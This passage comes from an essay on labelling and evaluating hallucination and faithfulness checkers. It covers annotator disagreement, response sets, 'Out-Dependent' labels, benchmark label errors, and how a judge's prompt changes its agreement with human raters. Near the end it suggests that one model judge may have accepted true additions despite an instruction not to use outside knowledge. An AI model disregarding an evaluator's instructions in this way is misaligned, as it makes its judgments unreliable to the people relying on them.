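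Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest average error, 18 percentage points, but its scores had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings. Those ratings averaged 86%, so a model could keep its error small by giving nearly every inference a similar high score. Deo and colleagues collected few ratings per inference to save money, which makes it hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a doubtful inference or a sceptical rater. The small number of ratings may explain some of the weak correlation. The models are also no longer current.

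Keeping every label also preserves careless ones. In VariErr NLI, another dataset in the competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation made sense. This can separate mistakes from reasonable differences. For example, an annotator who rejects claim B because "the customer never mentions Dr. Lee" has misread the call, but one who rejects it because the customer may have wanted a lower premium has a defensible reason.

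Raters could also select every answer they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection a *response set*. Suppose ten raters all think that claim C could reasonably count as supported or unsupported. If the form allows only one answer, seven might choose "unsupported" out of caution. A judge that would also select both answers, but tends to choose "supported" when allowed only one, would count as wrong even though its response set matches theirs. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. The judge chosen by agreement with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets.

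Researchers can add a category between faithful and unfaithful. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, label a summary sentence "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. In their example, a document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only someone who knows what the jacket stands for can confirm this. On average, about 9% of model-written sentences fell into this category.

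The new category would not help with claim B, because the call does not entail the motive even if we add the warrant about why customers usually switch. Under the formal definitions, claim B would be labeled "Fabricated", like claim E.

### The case for a single label

Many decisions need a yes or a no. A contact centre either shows a claim to its client or holds it back, and a doctor either signs a note or corrects it. Single labels also let researchers compare checkers with one familiar score. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that measuring progress fairly requires trustworthy test labels, ideally from many experts who all agree. They also want researchers to disclose how many annotators they used and how often those annotators disagreed.

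Collecting many opinions is expensive when the context is long. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid $0.30 for 20 ratings, but their texts were at most 20 words each. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes for each difficult example, often with a long document. At that pace, 50 ratings for each of FECT's 410 claims would take nearly 1,400 hours.

Seo and colleagues sampled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and used language models to find labels that might be wrong, so that human reviewers could focus on those. The reviewers checked 344 examples and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. Correcting the mislabelled examples and removing the ambiguous ones moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine checkers, and o1 from third to second.

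Their sample included 200 statements from the interview and meeting summaries, of which Tang and colleagues had labelled half supported and half unsupported. After the review, 112 were supported, 64 unsupported and 24 ambiguous, so the corrections mostly favoured the summaries. The original annotators may have been too strict, but the reviewers were judging a model's written argument against the existing label, and a persuasive argument may have swayed them.

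On the ambiguous examples alone, o1's macro-F1 was 9.4% and MiniCheck's was 30.9%. These scores are low partly because Seo and colleagues reviewed only examples where at least one of four other models had disagreed with the label. Their review would therefore have missed ambiguous examples on which all four models matched the label.

Unreliable labels can also harm checkers that learn from them. Chen and colleagues found that label errors significantly hindered detection when they were tied to particular kinds of example, but not when they were random. Disputed inferences could produce such non-random errors if, for example, annotators consistently judged claims about motives too strictly.

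A dataset that includes every rater's answer can provide both a single label and a record of disagreement. Users can derive the label with whatever threshold suits their decision, but they can't recover the disagreement if the dataset includes only the label.

### Agreement on a different question

Annotators can agree closely and still produce the wrong labels for a faithfulness check. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows this with short answers to general-knowledge questions rather than with dialogue. Suppose a model is asked what colour the sky is on a clear day. The reference answer is "Blue", and the model replies, "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." The reply is unfaithful to the reference, which does not support the added detail, but the annotators, following their rule, accept the detail as true. If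 a dataset has only one column for "hallucination", its labels could refer to either faithfulness to the reference or truth.

One person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness and a second labelled 300 of them; their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then gave language-model judges different prompts. One defined a hallucination as anything the reference contradicted or did not support, and another defined it as a contradiction or a false detail. In 300 answers written by a small model, Mistral-7B, the human annotator had found 153 hallucinations. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the answers with the first prompt and 176 with the second, and its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.62.

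GPT-5.4's first prompt told it to flag unsupported additions, and most of its flags may have been correct by that definition, so the 0.02 does not mean that it was a poor judge of faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating which criterion a benchmark's labels follow and checking automatic labels against human ones made under the same criterion.

Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed between the two prompts, at 0.69 and 0.71 on the same answers. The first prompt had told judges not to use outside knowledge, so Claude may have been accepting true additions despite that instruction. The researchers did not establish why the two models differed. Accepting true additions raises a judge's score when the labels measure correctness, but in a clinical note or a call summary it would let through true statements that nobody in the conversation made.
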